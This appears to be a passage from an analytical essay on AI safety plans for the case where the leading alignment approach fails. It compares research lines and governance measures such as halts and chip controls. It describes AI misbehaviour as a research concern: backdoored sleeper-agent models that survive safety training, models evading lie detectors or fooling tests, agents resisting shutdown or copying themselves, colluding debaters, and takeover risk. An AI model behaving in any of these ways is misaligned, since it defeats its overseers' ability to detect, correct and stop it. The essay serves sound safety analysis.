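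The paper's recommendations depend on who funds the work. It suggests that publicly funded projects take on Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because AI companies are unlikely to accept the cost while they fear falling behind. Of the two, it ranks Scientist AI higher, because that approach does not need people to break down every task and has no obvious performance ceiling.

Dung and Mai think the companies are well placed to combine debate with representation engineering. According to the table, both techniques would fail together only under bad generalisation, and Dung and Mai say the pair "prevents almost all failure modes". That is correct as a count, but bad generalisation is the most widely shared weakness in the table, and they name it as one of the most pressing research problems. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, or whether adding a small amount of it to ordinary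 training would prevent early deception.

They also recommend keeping some techniques in reserve. For example, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a training method that made this less likely. People have to notice a failure before they can turn to the reserve, so only the layers already in use can help with an unnoticed one.

### Breadth-first plans

The same reasoning applies to whole plans. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens contrasts Google's chain of conditions with a plan made of three actions, X, Y and Z. X works if condition A is true. Y works even if A is false, but needs condition B. Z works if both are false, but needs condition C. The plan still works if any two conditions fail.

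If three conditions each have an independent 70% chance of being true, a plan that needs all three succeeds 34% of the time, while a plan that needs only one succeeds 97% of the time. Shared causes of failure reduce the advantage of needing only one. If there is a 20% chance that something makes all three conditions false, and each condition still has a 70% chance of being true overall, that plan succeeds about 80% of the time.

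Dickens thinks Google's plan already has some breadth, such as alternative ways to make AI safe enough to help with alignment research. He wants more breadth at every level of a plan, but thinks it matters most at the start, where the main alternatives diverge. He also wants companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed, and governments to require separate plans for different speeds of AI progress.

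One commenter doubted that such a plan could exist. The commenter argued that in most scenarios people still have to build a chain of AIs in which each aligns its successor, and that this chain is much easier to weaken than to strengthen. This is a fair objection to technical plans, whose branches may all depend on the same chain. It is weaker against a plan with a branch in which people stop building stronger AI.

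Another commenter suggested filling training data with stories about well-behaved AIs, because this is cheap and does not interfere with anything else. Such stories reduced misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiments. But they depend on the model generalising well from its training, so they would add little protection against the weakness that six of Dung and Mai's seven techniques share.

### An independent layer that nobody pays for

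The main reply to this is that an independent safety layer is worth little if nobody will adopt it. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of building only AI that is no more capable than the AI of 2010. This would be safe, but it is not a serious proposal because there is so much to gain from more capable AI.

In the worked example, adding an independent layer that fails half the time cuts the probability of joint failure from 5.01% to 2.51%. If there is only a 20% chance that the developer will pay for the layer, the expected probability is 4.51%. It could be higher still if the developer's unwillingness to pay has the same cause as the other failures. Suppose that cause is a sudden leap in capability, and the race that follows makes the developer drop this layer because it is the most expensive safeguard. The layer is then missing exactly when the other three fail, and the probability of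 joint failure stays at about 5.01%.

*can the safety tax be highly concentrated* argues that developers could use slow, expensive and carefully vetted AI agents only for the few tasks that could lead to catastrophe, such as developing the next frontier model, and ordinary agents for the rest. Making 0.1% of actions a hundred times as expensive would raise the total cost by only about 10%.

The saving depends on how small that share is. At 1% of actions, the total cost roughly doubles. Developers would also have to know in advance which tasks were dangerous, and a misaligned agent might do damage during a task that looked routine. The proposal suits a safeguard that costs money with each use, but it helps less with iterated amplification, where much of the cost comes from training the system.

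Developers could also use a weaker version of a safeguard. *safety tax functions* treats safety as a matter of degree, with the level of risk depending on how much a developer is willing to spend. In the example, a cheap independent layer that fails 90% of the time, but which the developer is certain to use, also lowers the chance of joint failure to 4.51%. That matches the layer that fails half the time and has a one in five chance of being used, and the cheap layer is better if the developer would keep it during a race.

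## Which technical research is still useful if the plan fails?

Technical safety research can produce a method for making a system safe, such as a way to train models to be honest. It can also produce evidence that a system is unsafe, such as a record of a model sabotaging its work, or knowledge that applies to other systems, such as a rule for predicting when a trained behaviour will carry over to new situations.

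If the leading plan fails, a training method that does not work is useless, but evidence and understanding can keep much of their value because facts about neural networks remain true. However, evidence of failure adds little once everybody knows about the failure, and understanding helps only if people have time to build something with it.

Most of the effort currently goes into methods. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated how many people worked full-time on each line of research:

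| Research | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Feedback training and similar methods | More than 500 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | 100–200 |
| Emergent misalignment | 10–50 |
| How networks develop during training | 10–50 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 |
| Theory of how agents behave, including shutdown | 1–10 |
| The "learning-theoretic" theory of agents | 3 |

The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and Scientist AI has since attracted a lot of money. Even so, an extra researcher probably makes more difference in the small fields than in the large ones, if the small fields can produce anything useful.

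### Feedback training and debate

Training from human feedback works only if the raters recognise good work. Dung and Mai point out that the "reward model", a second network that learns to predict the raters' verdicts, must also represent their preferences faithfully. Arb Research lists other assumptions behind this training, including that AI progresses smoothly, that models cannot deceive people at the first attempt, and that training for what people want also removes what they do not want. If the plan has failed, at least one of these assumptions was probably false for the models that mattered.

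If the plan fails, feedback training keeps little of its value for stronger systems. It keeps some value if people notice the failure and stop at an earlier generation of models, because those models stay in use and the training still keeps them mostly helpful and honest. If nobody notices the failure, more feedback training may do harm by hiding faults. The basic recipe of rewarding the better of two answers would work on any system that learns from rewards, but nobody can predict what a new kind of system would learn from it.

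Dung and Mai note that this work turns an erratic pretrained model into one that follows instructions, so companies also have a commercial reason to fund it.

Debate also trains models on human verdicts, but it is meant to improve those verdicts first. The developer rewards whichever AI persuades the human judge, so the method works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

Debate can also help people make decisions, whether or not anyone uses it for training. After a noticed failure, it could help officials weigh technical claims they could not check themselves when deciding whether a company may resume work. In an unnoticed failure, a debate could expose a mistake that a single AI reviewer would miss, as long as the debaters did not collude. A change in how AI is built would do little to make debate less useful, because it requires systems that can argue but does not require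 people to understand how those systems work inside.

The main objection to debate is that it may not work in practice. According to Dung and Mai, debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas today's models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining. Arb Research describes what debate offers as "necessary but probably not sufficient". Debate could also speed up AI progress, because companies need a reliable way to score hard tasks before they can train models to do them.

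### Interpretability

Interpretability looks very valuable if the plan fails and nobody notices, because developers who can see what happens inside a model do not have to rely on how it behaves. Some researchers try to work out the whole algorithm a network runs. Others build probes to look for internal signs of something specific, such as lying. In "model diffing", researchers compare a network before and after fine-tuning, which is easier than studying a whole network because most of it does not change.

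All this assumes that what researchers are looking for has a stable form inside the network, and it may not. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity into separate concepts. Arb Research lists a paper reporting that autoencoders trained on the same data find different concepts, and another explaining that Google DeepMind gave the tool lower priority after poor results on practical tasks.

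Critics question whether lie detectors can tell a strategic lie from a reflexive response, or a model that means to deceive from one that is playing the role of a liar. Using a detector in training is also risky. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave found that it can make a model either honest or better at evading the detector.

If the plan fails and people notice, interpretability could show what went wrong and help them repair the method during a halt. It is least useful if the way AI works changes greatly. One small group of researchers argues that probes and similar tools depend on the present mathematics of neural networks running on graphics chips, and would not transfer to something like brain-inspired hardware. After a smaller change, researchers could probably rebuild the tools. Interpretability may also advance capabilities, since engineers who know how a network does a task may find ways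 to make it perform better.

### Evaluations and deliberately misaligned models

A behavioural test needs only a system's inputs and outputs, so it can still be useful after changes that would make interpretability methods fail. For example, *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any recorded run of an AI agent into a test of how the agent responds to shutdown.

It is hard to know whether a test would catch a model that was hiding something, so researchers deliberately make misaligned models and try their tests and corrections on them. In a 2024 experiment that Dung and Mai cite, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave models a "backdoor", a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The behaviour could survive a combination of training on human feedback, good examples and inputs chosen to provoke it. This is good evidence that a correction can leave a hidden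 fault in place, but weaker evidence about how often such faults arise, since the researchers put this one there.

Tests are among the most valuable things to have if the plan fails and nobody notices, provided they do not share the weaknesses of the developer's own audits. If people already know the plan has failed, tests mainly help them decide which existing models to keep using and when it is safe to resume development.

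Bowkis and colleagues point out that a more capable model has more ways to misbehave, which makes it harder to test. If the model will go on to do alignment research, someone has to show that it is not scheming and also estimate whether people could judge its research well enough to assess the next model.

If a company has trained a model on near-copies of a test, a pass means little, but clear misbehaviour is still informative. Testing therefore keeps much more of its value for finding faults than for showing that there are none.

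### How training generalises

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith calls the most fundamental problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers cannot safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to use its behaviour in safer situations to predict what it would do if it had one.

Random testing will usually miss very rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in every ten million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 0.1% chance of including a case. Theorists at the Alignment Research Center hope to estimate the probability of such events by analyzing the network itself, at least as accurately as sampling would.

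Most other work in this area is experimental. Some researchers trace a behaviour to the training examples that caused it, while others look for sudden structural changes during training. Many researchers are also interested in emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one narrow task to many others.

This research mostly produces understanding. If people notice the failure, a good theory of generalisation could explain why the training did not carry over. If nobody notices, the theory helps only when it predicts the problem and developers trust it over a set of clean audits. A change in AI design would make findings about particular models obsolete, though a general theory of learning should still apply.

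So far the field has more surprising findings than theory. Success would also help capability researchers, who want training to carry over to tasks they cannot grade.

### Scientist AI: prediction without goals

The leading plan is to give AI good aims, but Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build an AI with no aims of its own. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop this "Scientist AI". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people trains it to care about the consequences of its answers, which can give it unintended goals. Learning to imitate human text may also teach it human drives, such as self-preservation.

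Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system with three stages:

1. *Rewriting the data.* The system turns most text into a record of who said what. An article that claims X becomes "this author claimed X", with the source and date. Only direct measurements, completed computations, proofs and open hypotheses appear as plain statements about the world.
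2. *Prediction.* A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from its starting assumptions and the data. When the Predictor learns from a record that someone claimed X, the truth of X must be one of the explanations it considers. For harder questions, another component proposes intermediate statements and the Predictor gives each a probability, which leaves a chain of reasoning that people can inspect.
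3. *Use.* Ordinary program code sends questions to the Predictor. Before releasing an answer, the code asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the odds of harm compared with giving no answer. If the increase is above a threshold, the code withholds the answer.

The central rule is that training must not reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence invariance". It rules out rewarding a Predictor for pleasing users. It even rules out choosing the version that made the fewest errors in real use, because a model can reduce its errors by making the world easier to predict. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but training gives it no reason to prefer one effect to another.

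Scientist AI does not assume that developers can give a model the right aims or that human approval is a good guide to those aims. It does need a reliable way to rewrite the data, and the paper gives requirements for this but no finished algorithm. It also needs the Predictor to judge plain statements well in subjects where its data contain little except people's claims.

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper gives an upper limit on the probability of this:

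P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

The paper groups all possible Predictors by how far they are from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and C is how many times larger training could make that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny, because serious harm would require either many wrong safety judgements that fit together or very large errors. They expect C to be small because training does not reward such a pattern. To use invented figures, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit, R times C, would be one in a million. If C were a billion, the limit would be 100%, so it would provide no guarantee of safety.

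LawZero argues that C is small and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. One worry is that a network might develop internal planning because planning helps it predict, and the planner might then acquire goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous planner would either show up in the written reasoning or have to keep making coordinated errors, which training would penalize. This reply is reasonable for questions that resemble the training data, but less reassuring for questions about catastrophes that have never happened, where the data provide no direct check. The paper also concedes that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

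The argument covers only hidden goals in a single Predictor, not misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. But the paper itself says that competitive performance depends on separate assumptions, and a system that withholds answers will sometimes be less useful than one that gives them.

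In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September, it announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

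If the leading plan fails and people notice, a working Scientist AI could be extremely valuable, because they could keep using AI for research without relying on the kind of agent that failed. If nobody notices the failure, Scientist AI helps only if it is already checking other systems. It would evaluate the actions those systems propose, so it might still work on systems with a new design. If the leading plan works, Scientist AI may add little. One person at LawZero told The Logic that the team would still celebrate if other models became so safe that nobody bought its product.

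The main objection is that no working system exists yet. LawZero also has to compete with companies that have far more resources, and those companies may not want to pay for a separate safeguard. Success could also speed up capabilities. According to the paper, its guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor as part of an agent, and an accurate predictor could make that agent very capable.

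### Agents that do not resist shutdown

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes removing this reason without having to get the goal right. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states his condition, "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), as a requirement that the agent prefer one trajectory, or history, to another only if both have the same length.

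Suppose an agent earns money until people switch it off, either at noon or at six. It prefers earning £50 by noon to earning £30 by noon, and £500 by six to £300 by six. But it has no preference between any outcome where it stops at noon and any outcome where it stops at six. Thornley argues that such an agent can be useful while it runs and still not spend money to postpone its shutdown. Spending that money would leave it with less whichever time it stopped.

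*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues train agents to behave this way with an unusual reward. They compare the agent's result with the best possible result for a run of the same length, so a long run earns no more than an equally skilful short one. They also reduce the reward when the agent keeps choosing the same length.

In a simplified version, a perfect run scores 1, and each earlier run of the same length cuts the score by a further 10%. Over four rounds, an agent that always chooses the long run gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, while an agent that picks the length by flipping a fair coin averages 3.71. An agent that cannot remember earlier rounds can do no better than flipping the coin.

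Cullen and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares, collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The agents learned to collect close to the maximum number of coins for each game length and to choose nearly evenly between the lengths.

This approach does not assume that training gives an agent good aims, because an agent that is neutral about how long it runs should let people switch it off even if its aims are bad. But training must produce that neutrality, and it must carry over from coin games to situations with much more at stake. So the approach depends on good generalisation, as the leading plan does.

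POST could be very valuable once people notice a failure, because they could then switch the system off. Until then, it is worth almost nothing, and a misaligned agent could do a lot of harm. POST concerns how long an agent runs rather than how it works internally, so it could apply to new kinds of AI, though developers would have to repeat the training.

Another objection is that an agent that is neutral about shutdown has less reason to protect itself from accidents or attackers, so customers may prefer one that protects itself. Switching an agent off also achieves little if it has already copied itself. Thornley has also worked on that problem, in a post about using gaps in an agent's preferences to prevent self-replication, which Arb Research lists.

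### The mathematical theory of agency

Researchers in agent foundations ask what an agent is and what it would mean for one to be aligned, in terms that apply to any kind of system. Some of their most useful results are negative. For example, some people hoped that an AI would let humans switch it off if it was unsure what they wanted, but Sven Neth argued that this is not guaranteed. Max Harms proposed an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible, and later published what he called serious flaws in the proposal. Finding such flaws early could keep people from relying on a fallback that does not work.

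This research would lose the least value if the way AI is built changed, because it does not assume neural networks. If the plan's failure is noticed and AI development halts for a long time, the research might provide the basis for a different design, but it would not help directly if the failure goes unnoticed.

The main weakness of agent foundations research is that it is slow. Alex Altair, who works in the field, titled an essay *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. AI may speed up the proofs, but the choice of definitions is much harder to check. A correct theorem about a badly chosen definition could make people more confident in an unsafe system. A successful theory of agency could also help people build more capable agents.

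### How much value do evidence and understanding keep?

In a failure, the value of evidence is roughly

chance that it changes minds × chance that people then act × gain if they act.

So the objection is correct that evidence is worthless if nobody acts on it. The 3 points for tests in the earlier worked example also assumed that the tests would find the problem. If the model fools the tests half the time, they are worth 1.5 points. In a failure that people notice, new evidence might change minds only 10% of the time, which would make the tests worth 0.3 points.

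Whether people act depends partly on what kind of evidence they have. A company can dismiss an experiment with a planted backdoor by saying that nobody planted one in its own models. A record of its own model sabotaging the company's research would be harder to dismiss. Evidence is therefore more likely to matter if it concerns faults that arose on their own, in models that people use. It is also more likely to matter if outsiders can repeat the test.

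Understanding is also useful only if someone tries to apply it and has enough time. If people would need five years to turn a theory into a training method, the theory is worth little when they have only one year. The ability to halt AI development therefore makes understanding much more valuable. If nobody notices that the plan has failed, nobody will be looking for a replacement method, so understanding helps mainly by leading to better tests.

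Evidence keeps most of its value if the plan fails and nobody notices. Understanding keeps most of its value if people notice the failure with time to spare. Some methods also keep their value. Scientist AI and shutdown training could still work after the leading plan has failed, because neither requires the system to have good aims. Whether research is still useful therefore depends more on what it assumes than on whether it produces a method.

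The ratings below are rough judgements of how useful each line would be if the research itself went reasonably well.

| Research | Main product | Noticed failure | Unnoticed failure | AI built differently | Main case against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback training | Method | Low | None, or harmful | Uncertain | Companies fund it anyway |
| Debate | Method | Medium | Medium, unless debaters collude | High | May not work in practice |
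| Interpretability | Evidence | Medium | High, unless the model evades it | Low | Tools are still unreliable |
| Evaluations and test models | Evidence | Low to medium | High, if independent | Medium to high | A pass can mislead |
| How training generalises | Understanding | High, with time | Low | Medium | Helps capabilities |
| Scientist AI | Method | High | Medium, if already in use | Medium to high | No working system yet |
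| Shutdown-accepting agents | Method | High | Almost none | Medium | May not carry over from simple games |
| Theory of agency | Understanding | Medium, with a long halt | Low | High | Very slow |

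## Which governance measures are still useful if no alignment method works?

Turning a theory of how training generalises into a new method could take years, and an AI that accepts shutdown is safer only if somebody has the authority to shut it down. Governance can provide both the time and the authority. Whether a measure still does so after the leading plan fails depends on what it requires to work.

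Measures that slow or stop dangerous work can still be useful if no alignment method works, because they don't require judging whether a system is safe. Limits on computing power for AI research, export controls on chips and a protected lead over rivals slow the work, while a halt stops it. All of these require someone who knows where the chips are and has the power to intervene. Safety standards, audits and deployment licences, by contrast, compare a system with a requirement, so developers need a way to meet that requirement and there must be a test that shows whether they have.

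The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Measure | What it needs | Noticed failure | Unnoticed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards, audits and licences | A test that detects misalignment | High if the regulator can refuse every system, otherwise low | Low, or harmful |
| Published research and whistleblower protection | Outsiders who can judge what they learn | Low to medium | Medium to high |
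| Limits on research computing, export controls | Knowledge of who has the chips | Medium | Medium, if already in force |
| A halt on frontier development | Monitoring, legal power and political will | High | None until someone notices |

### When an audit certifies an unsafe system

If people notice that alignment has failed, a licensing law can be very useful. A regulator who knows that no system meets the standard can refuse them all, which amounts to a halt within that country. But the law must let the regulator refuse every applicant, perhaps for years, even when companies that have spent billions of dollars object.

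If the failure goes unnoticed, the regulator thinks that systems meet the standard. Suppose 40% of the systems that apply for licences are misaligned. If the regulator relies on the hypothetical audit described earlier, about 36% of the licensed systems will still be misaligned. If rejected companies retrain their models against the audit and apply again, the figure moves back towards 40%. Licensing then gives officials and customers false reassurance while barely reducing the danger.

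The current example in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors might use, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

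Auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is useful if developers have a method that works but skip it when rushed. Audits help much less if the method only seems to work, because a standard can't require a test that nobody has invented. Auditors who rely on the company's own evaluations will also miss the problems those evaluations miss. A voluntary commitment gives auditors no legal power to stop a release.

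Rules that get information out of companies look more useful if alignment fails and nobody notices. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, wants companies to publish almost everything about how they train their models, though not their customers' conversations. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present, he argues that this would improve safety research and let outsiders see unsafe practices. Outsiders who use different tests and have no product to sell have some chance of noticing a failure that the company missed. This openness also helps rivals catch up, which Kokotajlo welcomes but many governments would not.

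### Greenblatt's five plans

How much time safety researchers get depends largely on how much governments and companies are willing to do. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, arranges five plans in this order. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes them as follows:

| Plan | Political will | Lead time | What people do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
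| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and develop AI slowly under close control |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | Concentrate on safety work |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend its lead | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand over quickly to AI, perhaps by a "janky" method |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support | Almost none | Use limited computing power to get research out of the AI and prepare a plausibly safe hand-over |
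| E | Almost none | None | Try to create political will |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. Moving from E to D lowers the risk by about 30 percentage points and takes only a few committed people in each company, while moving from D to A lowers it by about another 38 but takes an agreement between great powers. These estimates help explain why Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter so much.

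The estimates compare different kinds of world, so they don't show what would happen if one of these worlds got ten extra years. A world willing to carry out Plan A would probably also have more careful developers and spend more on safety.

The risk estimates are also averages over easy and hard versions of alignment. Plans C and D are hurried forms of the leading plan, and both aim to hand over to AI. If no method has worked by the time the lead runs out, the company can hand over to a system it has not aligned or watch a rival go ahead. Someone preparing for failure should therefore care less about which plan has the lowest average risk and more about which plans let people extend the deadline. Plan A most clearly does, and Plan B might if the government used its lead to negotiate.

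### An off switch before a halt

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of MIRI's technical governance team, look at how governments might extend the deadline. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four scenarios for how the world might respond to advanced AI:

- *Light-Touch*: private companies keep developing AI with little government involvement, much as they did in 2025.
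- *US National Project*: the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere.
- *Threat of Sabotage*: great powers watch each other's AI projects and threaten to disrupt any that go too far, so progress stays slow.
- *Off Switch and Halt*: countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI work, and at some point use them.

They rate the risks of each. "Bad lock-in" means that a harmful arrangement, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent.

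| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own and follow mostly from how they describe the scenarios. They expect a misaligned superintelligence by default, which makes any path that ends in building one soon look bad. That assumption is appropriate for the narrower question of what helps if no alignment method works. In that case, a national project that wins the race has a superintelligence that nobody can align, and it doesn't matter which country wins. Mutual sabotage still slows AI down because it doesn't rely on alignment, but it could start a war. It also needs security that is strong enough to keep AI models away from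 terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see in.

The *off switch* is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI projects worldwide, and a *halt* is its use. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that there isn't enough support for a halt today, and ask governments to preserve the option. A government that thinks alignment will probably succeed could still want this option, and the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorists who want to misuse AI.

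A halt would have up to three stages. Governments would first respond to any emergency an AI system was already causing. A short pause of months or years would follow, and then a moratorium that could last decades. The United States could begin the pause alone if it had a large enough lead over China, but would otherwise have to bring China in from the start. Pausing alone would show that it took the danger seriously and give it time to negotiate.

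Most of the measures concern chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are easy to count and hard to hide in large numbers, and only a few companies make them. Governments would need to know where the chips are, what they are being used for, and how long a country that broke the agreement would take to build a dangerous system in secret, which Barnett and Scher call the "breakout time".

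Stopping dangerous AI projects gets harder every year because better algorithms reduce the number of chips they need. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the treaty banning biological weapons show that countries can give up a harmful technology. But Barnett and Scher point out that such technologies mostly had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful until its development must stop. They think the hardest part is persuading the people in charge to build an off switch for AI development.

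They also list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt, because people still have to solve alignment or find another way forward while it lasts. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but leave today's applications available. It says the halt might have to last for decades.

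### AI 2040: a ten-year slowdown in detail

The most detailed proposal so far is *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Its six authors include Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Greenblatt's most ambitious plan is similar and is also called "Plan A", so "AI 2040" is the clearer name for this proposal.

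Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the chip accounting in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. Inspectors at the few factories that can make them check that they go only to licensed customers.
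2. They find the existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side can send auditors and install devices that show what the chips are doing. These devices need another one or two years of development.

The AI Futures Project estimates that this process would find 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander applies the figure to each country separately, so China could hide at most 1.5% of its own chips, and the United States 1.5% of its own. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives China 8% of the world's AI computing power before the deal, so on Alexander's reading China could hide at most 0.12% of the world's total. If instead 1.5% of the world's chips went missing and all of them were in China, the hidden stock would be nearly a fifth of what China started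 with.

Sales records are also least reliable for smuggled chips, which a secret project would most likely use. There is no direct count of how many have reached China, so Epoch AI estimates the number with simulations based on indictments and investigative reporting. The 98.5% is therefore an estimate for a search that nobody has tried and that governments would have strong reasons to obstruct. According to Astral Codex Ten, a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI speeds up AI research. A much larger hidden stock would shorten that time.

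In the scenario, both countries gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capability in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. Very large numbers of AIs at that level then work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs limited powers of government, such as a veto over nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue.

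AI 2040 is thus a slower and more transparent version of the leading plan, with the option to halt AI progress. AI still does most of the alignment research, and people still have to judge it. If people noticed that alignment had failed, the option to halt could be extremely valuable, because they could keep AI at its mid-2030s level for as long as the agreement held. If they didn't notice, they would let progress resume, believing that the AIs had solved the problem. Kokotajlo also worries about hidden failures of this kind. The transparency and the extra years would give people more chances to catch one, but wouldn't guarantee that they did.

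The authors put the chance that something like their plan happens at 5–20%. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe is about 15% even if it does. This is about twice Greenblatt's 7% for a similar level of cooperation, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same outcomes.

### The dry tinder objection

The deal in AI 2040 slows software progress while the world keeps building chips. Forethought compares the chips to dry tinder, which makes a fire spread faster if anyone loses control of it. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, the explosion would be about 25 (5²) times as fast as without the deal if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 625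 (5⁴) times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in the first case and about 14 hours in the second.

The plan lets each side destroy the other's new computing power. The United States puts its data centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending permission. Forethought doubts that governments could detect a violation and respond within days, since a government that cheated could copy its models elsewhere or defend the data centres. It doubts even more that they would choose to respond. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and race. The factories and robots that could rebuild the data centres would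 also have to be destroyed, and by then these might be most of the economy.

The more dangerous the race would have been without the deal, the weaker this objection is, so it is weakest if alignment is hopeless. As Forethought points out, if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly make things worse. But if the default path carries a 10% risk and has no intelligence explosion, a failed agreement could create a danger that didn't exist before.

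Forethought leans towards stopping chip production and letting software improve slowly, at least at first, because the world could start building more chips later but would find it very hard to get rid of chips it already had. The drawback is that secret projects can obtain software far more easily than data centres. More computing power also lets developers use large models that reason in readable text, whereas better software might lead to smaller models whose reasoning nobody can read.

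A similar proposal came up in a LessWrong discussion with the AI Futures Project, where one participant thought heavy restrictions on the chip supply could gain 15–30 years in many possible futures. Another feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that AI 2040 does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He was open to the harsher version if the political will appeared. AI 2040 also includes a near-total shutdown, called Plan S, as an alternative, which he says "might even be better than Plan A".

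If no alignment method works, Plan S and limits on chips are clearly better than AI 2040, because they leave less behind that developers could use in an AI race. AI 2040 is better if AI at the level of top experts can solve alignment and people can recognise the solution.

### What ten years of delay would be worth

The value of a delay depends on how quickly research progresses during it and how long the agreement lasts. Suppose people solve alignment at a constant rate r per year while the pause holds, and the agreement collapses at a constant rate c. The chance that they find a solution within T years and before any collapse is

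r/(r + c) × (1 − e^(−(r + c)T)).

The chances below assume that agreements collapse at a rate of 5% a year and therefore last 20 years on average. All the rates are invented.

| Rate of solving alignment | 3 months | 2 years | 10 years | As long as the agreement lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.2% | 2% | 8% | 17% |
| 10% a year | 2.5% | 17% | 52% | 67% |
| 50% a year | 12% | 61% | 91% | 91% |

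If alignment takes a couple of years, most of the benefit comes early, and Greenblatt's Plan B would provide much of it. The extra eight years of Plan A help most in the middle row, where they add 35 percentage points. In the top row they add only about 6 points, and even an agreement with no end date would probably collapse before anyone solved alignment.

Kokotajlo's own estimate spans more than one row of the table because it depends on who does the research. He thinks a few months are not enough, partly because developers may have to stop several times and restart training with a different design. If only humans did the research, he thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough either. With a billion aligned AIs thinking a hundred times as fast as people, a few years might be enough. The lower rows therefore depend on AI doing alignment research that people can trust, which won't be available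 if the leading plan has failed. A planner preparing for that failure should look nearer the top of the table.

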